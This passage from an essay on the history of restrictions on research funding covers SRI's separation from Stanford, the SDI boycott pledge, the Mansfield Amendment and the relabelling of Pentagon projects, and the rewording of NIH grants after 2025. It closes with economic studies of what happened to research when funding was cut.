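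Lincoln Laboratory shows what might have happened without the separation. MIT kept it because its programmes complied with the new policy and its site was well away from the main campus. In the 1970s it briefly took on more health and energy research, then returned to military work. By 1985 the missile-defence programme was paying for about a quarter of its research, according to a letter in MIT's student newspaper that Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reported. In 1986 a second MIT review found that Lincoln had not broadened its work as the 1969 panel had wanted, and the provost, John Deutch, blamed priorities in Washington. The comparison is rough because the two laboratories did different kinds of defence work, but both remained mainly military although MIT kept only one, which suggests that the available money mattered more than who owned them.

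Opponents later tried to stop Draper's research directly. In 1983 they put a proposal on the ballot to make Cambridge, where the laboratory stood, a nuclear-free zone. Voters rejected it by 60% to 40% after the laboratory organised a campaign against it. If it had passed, the laboratory could presumably have moved to another town.

### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do contract research for industry in the western United States. According to Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), commercial clients did not bring in enough money, and the university had to advance SRI about $600,000 to keep it running. A new director pursued military contracts, and within a few years revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. By 1965 government contracts brought in 82% of revenue, and 78% of that was military, so military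 work accounted for about 64% of the total. Bauer and Cleaver, in a 1969 dissenting report on SRI, date the turn to the Korean War, when the government's share of SRI's research rose from 23% to 45% during 1950.

SRI is thus a fairly clear case of funding changing the direction of a whole institution. Individual scientists may not have changed topics, since an institute that grows this fast can hire people who already do the work its sponsors want. By 1968 it had 1,500 professional staff, compared with about 1,000 faculty members at the university.

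Protesters objected most to SRI's research on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia. Most members of a committee of faculty and students wanted to sell SRI to itself under a covenant that would forbid "morally offensive" research. Some preferred a sale without conditions, so that Stanford could get the best return and spend it well. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control and redirect the work. Only the covenant would have restricted the research once SRI left Stanford.

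In May 1969 Stanford's trustees decided to separate from SRI without restrictions, arguing that special limits would cripple a first-rate research organisation. They said they hoped it would adopt a stronger social agenda. The student activists had wanted Stanford to keep control, and had planned a newspaper advertisement titled "SRI is a Bad Risk" to put off buyers, according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection kept by former protesters.

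Under the terms set in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. On SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, that came to $580,000 a year, and at that rate the full sum would have taken 43 years to pay. Stanford would still receive a small share of the income from military contracts it no longer controlled.

SRI continued to do highly classified military research after the sale, and in the early 1970s it had 2,600 staff and revenue of $70 million, according to Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank*. The Online Archive of California's *Stanford Research Institute and SRI International reports 1959-1987* lists a 1973 study titled "Utility of nuclear weapons employment in peripheral conflicts". The sale did little at first to withdraw Stanford's endorsement, because the institute kept the name Stanford Research Institute. It also kept an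 account at the university's computer centre until February 1971, and protesters said it was using the centre for war research.

### Stanford bans secret research on campus

On 24 April 1969, while the trustees were still deciding about SRI, Stanford's academic senate adopted guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus. The guidelines restricted secrecy rather than military funding, so the university's military contracts, worth $16.4 million that year, could continue if their results were open. Students later examined about 100 Pentagon contracts still running at Stanford.

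The rule disqualified about $2 million in classified contracts at the Stanford Electronics Laboratories. One of the affected units, the Systems Techniques Laboratory, had closed by autumn. Leslie records that twenty-five of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI and six others went into business for themselves. Those contracts were worth about 40% of the disqualified total. The rest may have gone to the new businesses, moved elsewhere or ended.

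Few relocations are so well documented. The laboratories at both ends are named, and they were only a couple of miles apart. The trustees' decision in May had kept SRI available as a destination. If they had sold it with a covenant against certain kinds of research, or kept it and banned classified work there too, some of the engineers would have had to look farther away.

Researchers could get round such a ban without changing jobs. In 1966 Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's ties with the military, pointed out that Harvard publicly banned classified research but generally ignored violations. Its professors did classified work as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT.

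Sponsors could also adapt. *Scholars and Secrecy* (Carlson, 1967) reports that as universities increasingly refused secret contracts, a Stanford official complained that federal agencies were adding a right to review results to contracts that would normally be unclassified. A sponsor with this right may be able to delay or discourage publication without classifying anything, so a ban on classified work alone would not prevent it.

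Some defence money moved to universities that had no objection. The Pentagon's Project THEMIS gave $88 million over three years to universities in 42 states, and deliberately chose departments that had done little defence work. Bridger cites one scholar who thinks that protest at the leading universities helped bring about the programme, though the policy of spreading research money more widely dates from 1965, before most of the protests. Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, promoted his university to defence companies as a safer choice than its radical neighbours. In 1970 he promised that firms that hired its students could "avoid many of the extremist attitudes" found elsewhere. Northeastern's research contracts grew dramatically during the 1970s, but nobody has shown how many of these contracts MIT or Harvard had refused. The Mansfield Amendment of 1970, which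 tied Pentagon research money to specific military purposes, was also changing the market at the time.

Stanford's ban did keep secret projects off the campus, which was its narrower purpose. When many universities had similar rules, they could also influence the funder. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) reported that Pentagon officials, under pressure from Harvard and other universities that refused restricted work, said that year they would drop plans to withhold publication of some missile-defence research. A single university with such a rule would have lost the contract, but a large group of them got better terms, including for researchers who wanted the money.

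### The pledge of 1985 and 1986

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, as a research programme for defences, some of them based in space, against nuclear missiles. Its office for funding university research began recruiting in the spring of 1985 and soon had some 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". By 1986 about 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers had signed it, along with 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers. By May of that year majorities in 59 physics departments had signed, according to the organisers' count in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

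The pledge was a funding-source restriction that individual scientists imposed on themselves. According to its text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, scientists who took part in the programme would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity". By refusing, they hoped to withhold that endorsement and turn the public and Congress against the programme, and so help stop it.

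The organisers had good reason to think that the programme wanted to use the universities' names. In March 1985 the head of its university office, James Ionson, told researchers that academic participation would add prestige and credibility and encourage Congress to be more generous. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that Ionson later called the suggestion that his office was founded partly to win support on campus "absolute garbage". MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected to Ionson's approach and said that the university "will not be so used". But MIT let its staff accept the money, on the understanding that nobody should treat this as the university's endorsement.

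In 1988 the members of the American Mathematical Society voted for a similar separation. Under their motion, the society would lend no support to the programme and nobody representing the society should help to obtain the programme's money, but individual mathematicians remained free to apply. Neither this vote nor Gray's statement could have stopped a project, but both made it harder to claim that the programme had institutional backing.

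Signing the pledge was a greater commitment, although many signatories probably gave up little. They included Steven Weinberg and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who worked on fundamental theory and astrophysics and had no obvious need of missile-defence grants. At industrial and national laboratories, organisers wrote a letter to Congress instead, because staff there had little control over who paid for their work and a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign for some of them. Simon Worden, an SDI official, argued that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed any of the petitions, and that very little of the programme was basic research. If he was right, the programme did not need most of the people who refused its money.

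Most physicists did not want the research to stop. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the missile-defence programme, commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%.

### What happened to the missile-defence money

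University funding from the programme grew while people were signing the pledge. Science for the People's *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of a magazine that opposed military research, gives $24 million for 1985, $133.4 million for 1986 and $101.3 million for 1987, in 1982 dollars. Campus spending thus rose more than fivefold in 1986 despite the boycott. It might have risen further without the pledge, but with some 3,000 inquiries the programme probably did not lack applicants, even if many inquiries never became proposals.

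The 24% fall in 1987 is weak evidence that the boycott had an effect. Congress gave the whole programme $3.5 billion that year instead of the $4.8 billion the programme had asked for, according to The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, so the university office may have had less to spend than it had planned.

Some of the money supported research that scientists wanted to do for other reasons. J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, where the pledge had begun, used it to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. Charles wrote that for Shealy the programme was a way to fund this research and had nothing to do with shooting down missiles. This looks like selection, with the programme funding an existing interest rather than creating a new one. If many grants were like Shealy's, a successful boycott would have deprived universities of some semiconductor research and the programme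 of useful results, without changing what most physicists studied.

The programme could also buy research outside the universities. Draper Laboratory, which had taken in research from a university, worked on pointing and tracking technology for beam weapons, the kind of work the signatories refused to do. Brookhaven, a national laboratory that did not design weapons, started two SDI projects, a $4 million facility for studying radiation effects and an $11.5 million facility for testing neutron beams.

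A British version of the pledge had a similar result. By November 1986, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments its promoters approached had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. By then, Britain had received £25.7 million in contracts, including £8 million for government laboratories and £6.5 million for a study of a European defence system.

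The boycott may have had more influence on Congress, which also cut the programme's next budget request. According to The Scientist, many members doubted that the technology would work and resented the administration's new interpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Congress gave weight to technical studies, including one by the American Physical Society on beam weapons. Scientists therefore probably did help to limit the programme, but there is better evidence that their expert criticism had an effect than that their refusal to take the money did. The pledge worked well as a way to withhold endorsement. The university office had advertised an overwhelming response from academics, and the organisers could answer that most researchers in each of 59 physics departments had refused.

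### Pressure on those who signed and those who did not

Scientists who signed the pledge risked losing other Pentagon grants they held or hoped to get. At his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, who became the under-secretary of defence responsible for research, said he was not keen to give money to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". If the Pentagon had acted on this, a chemist who refused missile-defence money could have lost an unrelated Navy grant. The remark may have discouraged some opponents from signing, in which case more scientists opposed the programme than the number of signatures suggests.

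Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had been the vice-president in charge of its defence laboratories during the disputes of the late 1960s, shared the critics' concern about the goals of SDI. But in February 1987, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged scientists not to press colleagues about whose money they took. Academics constantly judge one another's work, and he thought this system would suffer if they also judged which political causes were just. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that politics already influenced how the government distributed research money, so the pressure came from both sides.

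Siekevitz's reply is true but does not remove Ruina's worry. A young physicist in a department where most professors had signed would have known what the people deciding on her promotion thought of the programme. She might have signed without conviction or decided not to write a proposal, and both would look like free choices in the organisers' count. Ruina's objection is weaker against MIT's 1969 rule, because an identifiable committee applied it to proposals and people could challenge it openly. It is also unclear how strong the pressure was in practice, since Shealy took the money at Cornell and the programme had no trouble finding others who would.

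## The same research described in two ways

Relabelling is hard to trace because researchers who rewrite a description seldom publish the old one alongside it. The Mansfield Amendment, an American law, created an exception by requiring Pentagon officials to record the military purpose of every research project they funded, while the scientists continued to describe the same projects in their own words. In 1971 a group at Stanford compared the two sets of descriptions.

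### What Mansfield wanted

Senator Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, thought universities depended too much on the armed forces. He calculated that in fiscal year 1970 the Pentagon would spend $311 million on the kind of basic research universities do, while the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, would spend $277 million. *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, in Physics Today, reports that he hoped to cut the Pentagon's support for academic research to a quarter of the NSF's by the end of the next fiscal year. Congress could then decide whether civilian agencies should make up the difference.

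His provision became section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the defence department from spending that year's money on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This use restriction was unusual because it stopped a military funder from paying for research that was too loosely connected to military needs.

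At first the Pentagon expected to change nothing. The office of its research director, John Foster, wrote that it had long supported only relevant research and foresaw no new kind of review. Mansfield replied that Congress "does not attempt to enact futile gestures". In December 1969 the deputy secretary of defence, David Packard, ordered project managers to state each project's purpose and military function in writing, and to end any project without a military function.

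Foster's deputy, Donald MacArthur, told Physics Today that each project officer would write a paragraph showing that the project conformed. He found it very difficult to connect a project with a military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". Few projects would fail to conform if three steps were allowed. For example, a theorem about weak signals in noise leads to a better receiver, the receiver to a better radar, and the radar to air defence.

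The law also gave scientists a reason to keep their descriptions of the same work separate. Campus researchers had told protesting students that their work was "pure", and they worried that they would have to defend it to those students if they justified it as militarily relevant.

### How the armed forces checked 6,600 projects

At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon had applied the law. The figures in the table come from *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, which GAO sent him in June 1970.

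| Reviewing body | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| All | about 6,600 | 434 | 6.5% |

Of the 434 disqualified projects, 220 involved money from the 1970 fiscal year, totaling $8.8 million of a $379 million budget. Most of that had already gone to the projects or paid for the services' own laboratories, so the Pentagon cancelled $2.2 million of planned spending, about 0.6% of the budget. GAO warned that a single year's figure understates the effect because many projects had run for a decade or more. The 72 Air Force projects that lost $3.9 million in 1970 had previously received nearly $19 million.

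Reviewers could rewrite a project's description instead of rejecting the project. The Navy had a category for projects that failed the test as described but would pass if staff revised the title or stated objectives. The Air Force had one for work that was relevant but "inadequately justified". The Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, decided that almost all of its statements of relevance needed clarifying, and told its scientific divisions to rewrite them in plain language. The rewriting could be honest, since a project can have a military use that nobody has written down. But officials told GAO that with "the proper phrases" nearly any project could count as relevant.

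The results depended heavily on who was judging. In the Navy's general physics programme, the two lowest levels of review disqualified five of 200 projects, but the final number disqualified was 47. The Chief of Naval Research suggested that a similar gap in astronomy arose because senior reviewers lacked the enthusiasm of officers who worked directly with the projects. In the Air Force, a senior official reinstated 73 of 88 astronomy projects that a committee had rejected, because he saw uses for them in communications and surveillance. The Pentagon had not given anyone a definition of "direct and apparent", and an official in Foster's office thought it should not.

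ARPA, later renamed DARPA, was paying two universities to develop computer methods for the behavioural sciences. The project had cost $4.1 million so far, with another $5.5 million planned. The universities described tools that a behavioural scientist could use to collect and organise data and test theories. ARPA's statement of relevance listed mapping harbour depths, finding patterns in reports of missile sites, and studying why a few fighter pilots in Korea shot down so many aircraft. Both descriptions could be accurate, since general-purpose software has many uses. GAO thought the project might suit the NSF better.

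Most of the projects that the services dropped would have been hard to justify under any wording. The Air Force gave up a study of whistling swans in Chesapeake Bay, which it had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft. The Navy ended 14 years of support for research on diet and tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. Other funders could take over some of this work. The Air Force's rabies researcher already had a rabies grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the NSF had asked for a larger budget to pick up good projects that the Pentagon dropped. The Pentagon was also cutting its research budget by 13 to 15% that year for other reasons, and the long-run effects of its withdrawal are a separate question from the effects of the review.

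### Congress loosens the test

The strict wording lasted less than a year. Section 204 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), enacted on 7 October, required only that the defence secretary think a project had "a potential relationship" to some military function. The relationship no longer had to be direct or apparent, and the function no longer had to be specific. The defence secretary, whose department wanted to spend the money, now decided whether a project qualified. Congress kept Mansfield's larger aim only as a declaration, in Section 205, that the government should spend more on basic research and channel a larger share of it through the NSF.

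GAO's *Implementation Of Section 203, Public Law 91-441* later examined the same phrase in another part of the act, which covered research that defence companies started themselves and charged to the Pentagon. It concluded that practically any such project could qualify. For example, the Pentagon had accepted a project on distilling fresh water from polluted water, on the grounds that it wanted to reduce pollution at its own bases. None of the 63 companies that negotiated spending limits in 1971 had its limit reduced for failing the test.

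The same thing happened in university research, according to *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (Berkeley Study Group, 1981), an article by activists who wanted tighter limits. They believed that the original amendment had a significant and immediate effect, which is hard to reconcile with the small sums in GAO's review. By their account, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, then stressed in a 1979 memorandum that basic research in general was of long-term interest to the department, so that all research might count as potentially useful. In 1980 George Gamota, a Pentagon research director, said that academics across the country kept asking him whether the amendment had stopped the department from supporting basic research, and he answered "No, absolutely not."

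The current law, Section 4001 of the U.S. Code, is looser still. It requires only that the relevant secretary consider a project "of potential interest" to the department.

### The 111 contracts at Stanford

The Stanford group worked within a programme of courses that students had started. It studied all 111 Pentagon contracts held by faculty on 9 February 1971, of which 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million, and 15 for development, worth $1.5 million. Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers summarised the results in *Science* in November 1974, in an article reprinted on the blog Science and Revolution.

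For each project, the group compared the faculty member's description with a short statement that the Pentagon's monitor had filed at the Defense Documentation Center, although a few contracts had no such statement. It invited the researchers to comment. It then used code numbers in the Pentagon's statements to look up the published military objective behind each contract, and found one for all but six contracts. Some of the Army matches were educated guesses.

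The two descriptions often differed greatly. The physicist William Spicer had an Army contract to study amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms lack the regular arrangement of a crystal. He wanted to know how this disorder changes their electronic properties, and his main method was photoemission, in which light knocks electrons out of a material. In its statement, the Army described the same work as research on how disorder affects electron emission, which it called crucial to the photocathodes in night-vision devices. Photocathodes turn faint light into electrons, which the device can then amplify.

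Spicer called this a misstatement and wrote that "absolutely no connection can be made" between his studies and night vision. He later explained that practical photocathodes used two families of materials. One was too different from the germanium he was studying, and the other stopped working long before it became as disordered as his samples. He conceded that he could not completely rule out a contribution to night vision, but thought the Army's grant no more likely to produce one than a grant from the NSF or NASA.

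Robert Mace, the Army official who monitored the contract, said that computer processing had made the wording stilted but that the statement was accurate. The Army research office's chief scientist, John Dawson, could see why Spicer disagreed but rejected his claim that there was no connection. "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder," he said. Spicer probably knew why the Army was interested, since his paper appeared in the proceedings of an Army conference on night vision. The director of the Army's night-vision laboratory told the conference he hoped the sessions would let academics tailor their research to the laboratory's work.

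The two descriptions differed partly because Spicer described what he was trying to find out, while the Army described why it was paying. A university committee that read only Spicer's proposal would have seen nothing military in it, just as Bremen's university saw only basic research in its meteor-dust project. A committee that had the Army's statement would have seen research on a weapon sight or something close to it.

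### The Pentagon's reply

In a position paper, the Pentagon accepted that the descriptions differed. It explained that faculty members left out military relevance because its brochures did not ask for it, while its staff included it because they used the filed statements to screen projects for relevance. The Pentagon also saw "some truth" in the allegation that the Mansfield Amendment had provoked the differences, because the services had to spell out the relevance of all their research during the 1970 review.

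Glantz and Albers rejected the idea that officials had invented the military descriptions after the amendment to justify the research to Congress. They argued that most of the contracts had begun before the amendment and already met its test. Mace likewise told the group that the statements put into writing the principles the Army had always followed in awarding its money.

GAO's review gives reason to doubt Mace's account of his own office. The Durham office had supported one mathematician's work on Riemann spaces for 15 years, at a cost of about $343,000, mainly because of his reputation. GAO found no sign that anyone had considered the Army's needs in any of the eight renewals. The office had also paid for work on Riemann surfaces that its own laboratories said had no direct application to their needs. The Army had therefore funded at least some basic research without a military reason.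 By February 1971 the services had marked such projects for termination, so the Stanford group was looking mostly at contracts that had passed the services' review.

The Pentagon also had a motive for not asking scientists to write the military description themselves. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, explained that asking them to might drive away top scientists. Keeping two descriptions allowed the Pentagon to hire people who would not have signed the military one.

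### How money can bias choices without biasing results

Glantz and Albers concluded that the scientists were right to see their work as an objective search for truth, but that the availability of money biased which projects they pursued. Their evidence was how the Pentagon chose projects to fund.

Planners began with a military task, such as a foot soldier talking to his commander. From this they derived a piece of equipment, then a technical requirement such as circuits that use very little power, and finally a list of research topics. Each proposal needed approval from referees from the National Academy of Sciences, who judged its scientific merit, and from scientists in a military laboratory, who judged whether success would help their own work. The Pentagon received four to ten proposals for each one it accepted, so it could turn down good science that did not fit. Pentagon representatives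 sometimes suggested projects, but the group found no sign that they pressured anyone who was not interested.

This is mostly selection, since the applicants proposed the topics themselves. But according to the article, many universities also encouraged faculty members to develop interests that would attract funding, and over the years this could change what a department studied. Pentagon officials also told the group that without their interest, laser physics at Stanford would have had less support, another agency would probably have paid for different projects, and theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. But these officials wanted credit for the results, and the group had no comparable university without defence money to test their opinions against.

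Sometimes the sponsor's interest was unrelated to the researcher's question. The Navy paid for a Stanford accelerator although most of the physics done with its electron beam had no apparent military use. A Navy official explained that the machine's large refrigerator, which cooled it to the temperature of liquid helium, would help engineers build compact electronics for ships.

Noam Chomsky, who had sat on MIT's 1969 review panel, gave a different account in a conversation recorded in 2016. He thought taxpayers were financing the future electronics industry through the Pentagon, and that "the military didn't care what you were doing". If he was right, the statements of relevance were a cover story for Congress. The two-sided approval process is strong evidence against his account for research contracts in 1971, although the Army's mathematicians fit it quite well.

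### The historians' dispute

Historians have debated the same question about American physics as a whole. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), a study of the field that produced the maser and the laser, Paul Forman argued that physicists had only an illusion of autonomy. In his view, military money had drawn them towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, and they had mistaken this for the natural course of their science.

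Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that talk of distortion presupposes a true physics that would have developed without a patron's interference. He rejected that idea, arguing that physics is what physicists do and that somebody always pays for it. This is a good objection to the word "distortion", but it leaves open whether physicists would have studied different things under another patron. The Pentagon officials' remarks about lasers and statistics at Stanford suggest that they would have. This supports Forman on the facts, even if Kevles is right that neither version of physics would have been the natural one. Spicer's protest fits Forman's picture of scientists who do not notice their patron's influence, but it would fit equally well if the patron had not influenced Spicer.

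Naomi Oreskes extended the argument to oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021). During the Cold War, the US Navy needed to hide its submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid generously for research on the deep ocean and the sea floor. The oceanographers she studied, like the Stanford scientists, generally thought of themselves as free. Oreskes argued that the Navy's money produced a great deal of reliable knowledge but also left areas of ignorance, especially about the ocean as a habitat.

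Her case is stronger than Stanford's because the Navy dominated the field for decades and we can see what it neglected. But her history only shows what happened under the Navy, and nobody can say how much marine biology a civilian patron would have funded. A ban would matter most in a field like this, where a laboratory that refused Navy money would have had few other places to apply.

### How the Pentagon words its calls for AI research

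Stanford's researchers could leave out military purposes partly because nobody asked them to include any. The Pentagon's calls for proposals now state such purposes, as Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) show in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They collected 7,187 documents from calls issued between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely, with an emphasis on AI.

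Many of the calls for basic research also mention military needs. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asks for "blue sky" research and quotes the Pentagon's definition of basic research, which excludes work with specific applications in mind, but it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for historically Black colleges suggests that research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could support artillery targeting. Another call, on networks of battlefield sensors and devices, funds its core programme as basic research and offers a route to applied funding afterwards.

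Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about how their work might be used, and that the funding calls steer them towards military ends. The quotations support the claim about the label. A university that banned military research but exempted basic research, and accepted the sponsor's classification, would have to allow the lidar project. The evidence for steering is weaker, because a call shows what an agency hoped to fund, not what researchers went on to study. Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics, so most applicants probably worked near the topic already.

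Officials also adapted their descriptions to what researchers wanted to work on. In 2018 they complained in one call of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and in several calls they forbade applicants to use it. By 2024 the Bush fellowship's sections on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science all stressed the importance of AI. In an earlier programme for social scientists, officials changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. Such changes make it easier for a researcher to find military money for an existing project.

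Universities make similar distinctions. Carnegie Mellon University receives 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. In a debate there about the ethics of this funding, "non-weapons" research included Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

### Rewording American grants since 2025

The largest recent body of evidence on relabelling concerns restrictions on topics rather than on funders. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop supporting work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reports that the NIH terminated 2,291 grants and froze another 1,534 between February and August. In March 2025 the NIH told staff that if a grant did not support DEI activities but contained related language, they should ask for a new text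 without it. The NIH was still willing to fund these projects, so rewording could be enough. Rewording does not help a researcher whose university refuses defence money unless the rule depends on the project's purpose, as most German civil clauses do.

Researchers and officials did change the words they used to describe grants. A study in *The BMJ* covered 17,701 NIH grants and a list of politically sensitive words that news organisations had compiled. According to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*, the frequency of these words in new grants fell by 25% between January 2024 and June 2025. The fall was steepest between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office, so the guidance cannot explain all of it. Among 1,967 grants that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, the 2025 abstracts had lost the listed words at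 ten times the rate of other words. This result is stronger because a change in the mix of grants cannot explain it.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed 37,790 continuing NIH awards from 2024 to 2025 to find out whether the research had changed as well. Of the 5,461 awards whose summaries contained terms from a list that the NIH later used for screening, 39.7% had lost every such term a year later, compared with 4 of 5,242 in the previous year. Some of the rewriting happened after the NIH had issued the award, which may also explain part of the early fall in the *BMJ* study.

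Names of ethnic groups often disappeared along with the diversity language, although they had helped show who took part in the research. In grants with clinical trials, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the title named Black populations than when the grant did not mention them. The NIH uses software to sort its spending into categories based on the text of grants, so the edits also changed its statistics. Among continuing projects in its minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries kept the label, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. About a fifth of the net fall in the category's funding in the study's data came from such projects, which were still running. Anyone who used the category to measure how much research had ended would have counted them as lost.

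To see whether the aims had changed, reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name. In 20 cases only the wording had changed, and one summary had been completely rewritten. The other 49 restated an aim, outcome or treatment that had concerned the group. The research in those projects could have been redirected, or just relabelled more extensively.

Xie and colleagues therefore turned to the registry of clinical trials, which the reviews did not govern.

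| What happened to linked trials | Summary dropped the group's name | Summary unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Active trial stopped or suspended by September 2026 | 8 of 179 (4.5%) | 13 of 529 (2.5%) |
| Trial's entry criteria no longer named the group | 7 of 45 (15.6%) | 5 of 105 (4.8%) |
| Project registered a new trial naming the group | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The trials changed much less than the summaries, as one would expect if most of the projects were relabelled. The numbers are too small to rule out some redirection, particularly in the entry criteria. Most of the awards also have no linked trial, so their research may have changed in ways that no public record shows.

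Rewording did not protect everyone. Of the 2024 awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7% were at some point recorded as terminated, compared with 4.8% of all awards, though many of the terminated awards may since have been reinstated. The gap was still about 38 percentage points after adjusting for the number of flagged terms in each award, the institute that funded it and the type of grant. Here the administration seems to have objected to the subject itself. Rewording gets research past people who only look for certain words, but not past people who care enough about the subject to look further. The same would presumably be true of a university committee that applied a civil clause.

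Evidence from the NSF is thinner. Grist (2026), an environmental news site, found that the number of NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common. It attributed the fall partly to NSF staff approving fewer climate grants and partly to researchers avoiding the phrase, but a word count cannot separate the two. *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*, published by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, has the same problem. Its analyst suspected that applicants had changed their terms "while still pursuing the same sorts of ideologically tilted research", and planned to follow individual scientists to find out.

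Funding agency officials have also had to work out which words cause trouble. Government Executive (2026) reported that NIH staff must certify whether a text-analysis tool has flagged a grant, but have not received the list of terms it looks for. One programme director and some colleagues compiled their own list from grants that had run into difficulty. It included "gender", "racism", "climate change" and "vaccine acceptance".

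## What happened to research when funding was cut off

When the NIH objected only to a grant's wording, researchers could often keep the money by changing the text. If a funder stops paying altogether, researchers have to find another funder, take the work elsewhere or give it up. Economists have studied three American cases. The Pentagon withdrew most of its money from universities in the 1970s, federal agencies made sudden cuts to dozens of narrow research programmes in the 2000s and 2010s, and from 2001 the government limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells.

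### How the comparison works

Suppose the defence ministry stops paying for radar research at every university in a country. If 100 radar researchers wrote 200 papers a year before the cut and 170 afterwards, the cut seems to have cost 30 papers. But output might have grown without the cut, so economists also follow a comparison group that the cut did not affect. If 100 ultrasound researchers went from 200 papers to 220 over the same years, the radar researchers would presumably have reached 220 too, and the cut cost 50 papers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

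effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A is the affected group's output, C is the comparison group's output, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. In the example, the effect is (170 − 200) − (220 − 200) = −50.

The comparison works only if the two groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the cut, though one group can be more productive than the other. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups' output moved in parallel in the years before the cut.

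Comparing fields with parallel histories can still mislead. The ministry may have cut radar because it saw the field running out of ideas, in which case output was about to fall anyway. A health council may have doubled its ultrasound budget in the same year. Some radar researchers may have expected the cut and left early. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), whose *Growing Stem Cells* is also a guide to the method, therefore recommend looking for a policy that surprised researchers and a comparison field that it did not affect. They warn that it can be hard to separate a rule's effect from the effects of everything else that changed under the same president.

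Researchers who switch topics can distort this comparison, much as relocated projects distort a comparison of universities. If former radar researchers wrote the 20 extra ultrasound papers, the cut reduced radar output by 30 papers, not 50, and 20 of those 30 reappeared as ultrasound papers. Tracking individual researchers would reveal the switch but could miss the decline of radar as a subject, while tracking topics would reveal the decline but not what the researchers did next.

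### The Pentagon's retreat from universities

Between 1945 and 1970 the Department of Defense was the most important funder of American university research in the physical sciences and engineering. That funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied the effects in *Retreating from Science*. The review that followed the Mansfield Amendment had cancelled very little, so most of the fall must have come in other ways. In their introduction, quoted in the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, they mention both smaller budgets from Congress and restrictions on what the military could fund.

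The economists combined about a dozen sources, including Pentagon contracts, NSF grants, university accounts, publications, patents and records of doctoral graduates, mostly from 1960 to 1990. The most useful was an NSF register of scientists, which let them identify the university researchers who had Pentagon money in 1970. They could then measure how much each person, department and field depended on the Pentagon, and track the more and less dependent ones through the cuts.

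| Who or what they followed | What happened after 1970 |
|---|---|
| Early-career scientists with Pentagon money in 1970 | More likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry; some became more likely to patent |
| Universities and fields that relied on the Pentagon | Fewer scientists, fewer new PhDs, fewer publications |
| The United States compared with other countries | A smaller American lead in the fields the Pentagon had supported |
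| Technologies close to those fields | Fewer patents that drew on science |
| Defence technologies | More patents that drew on science at first, then a long-run decline |

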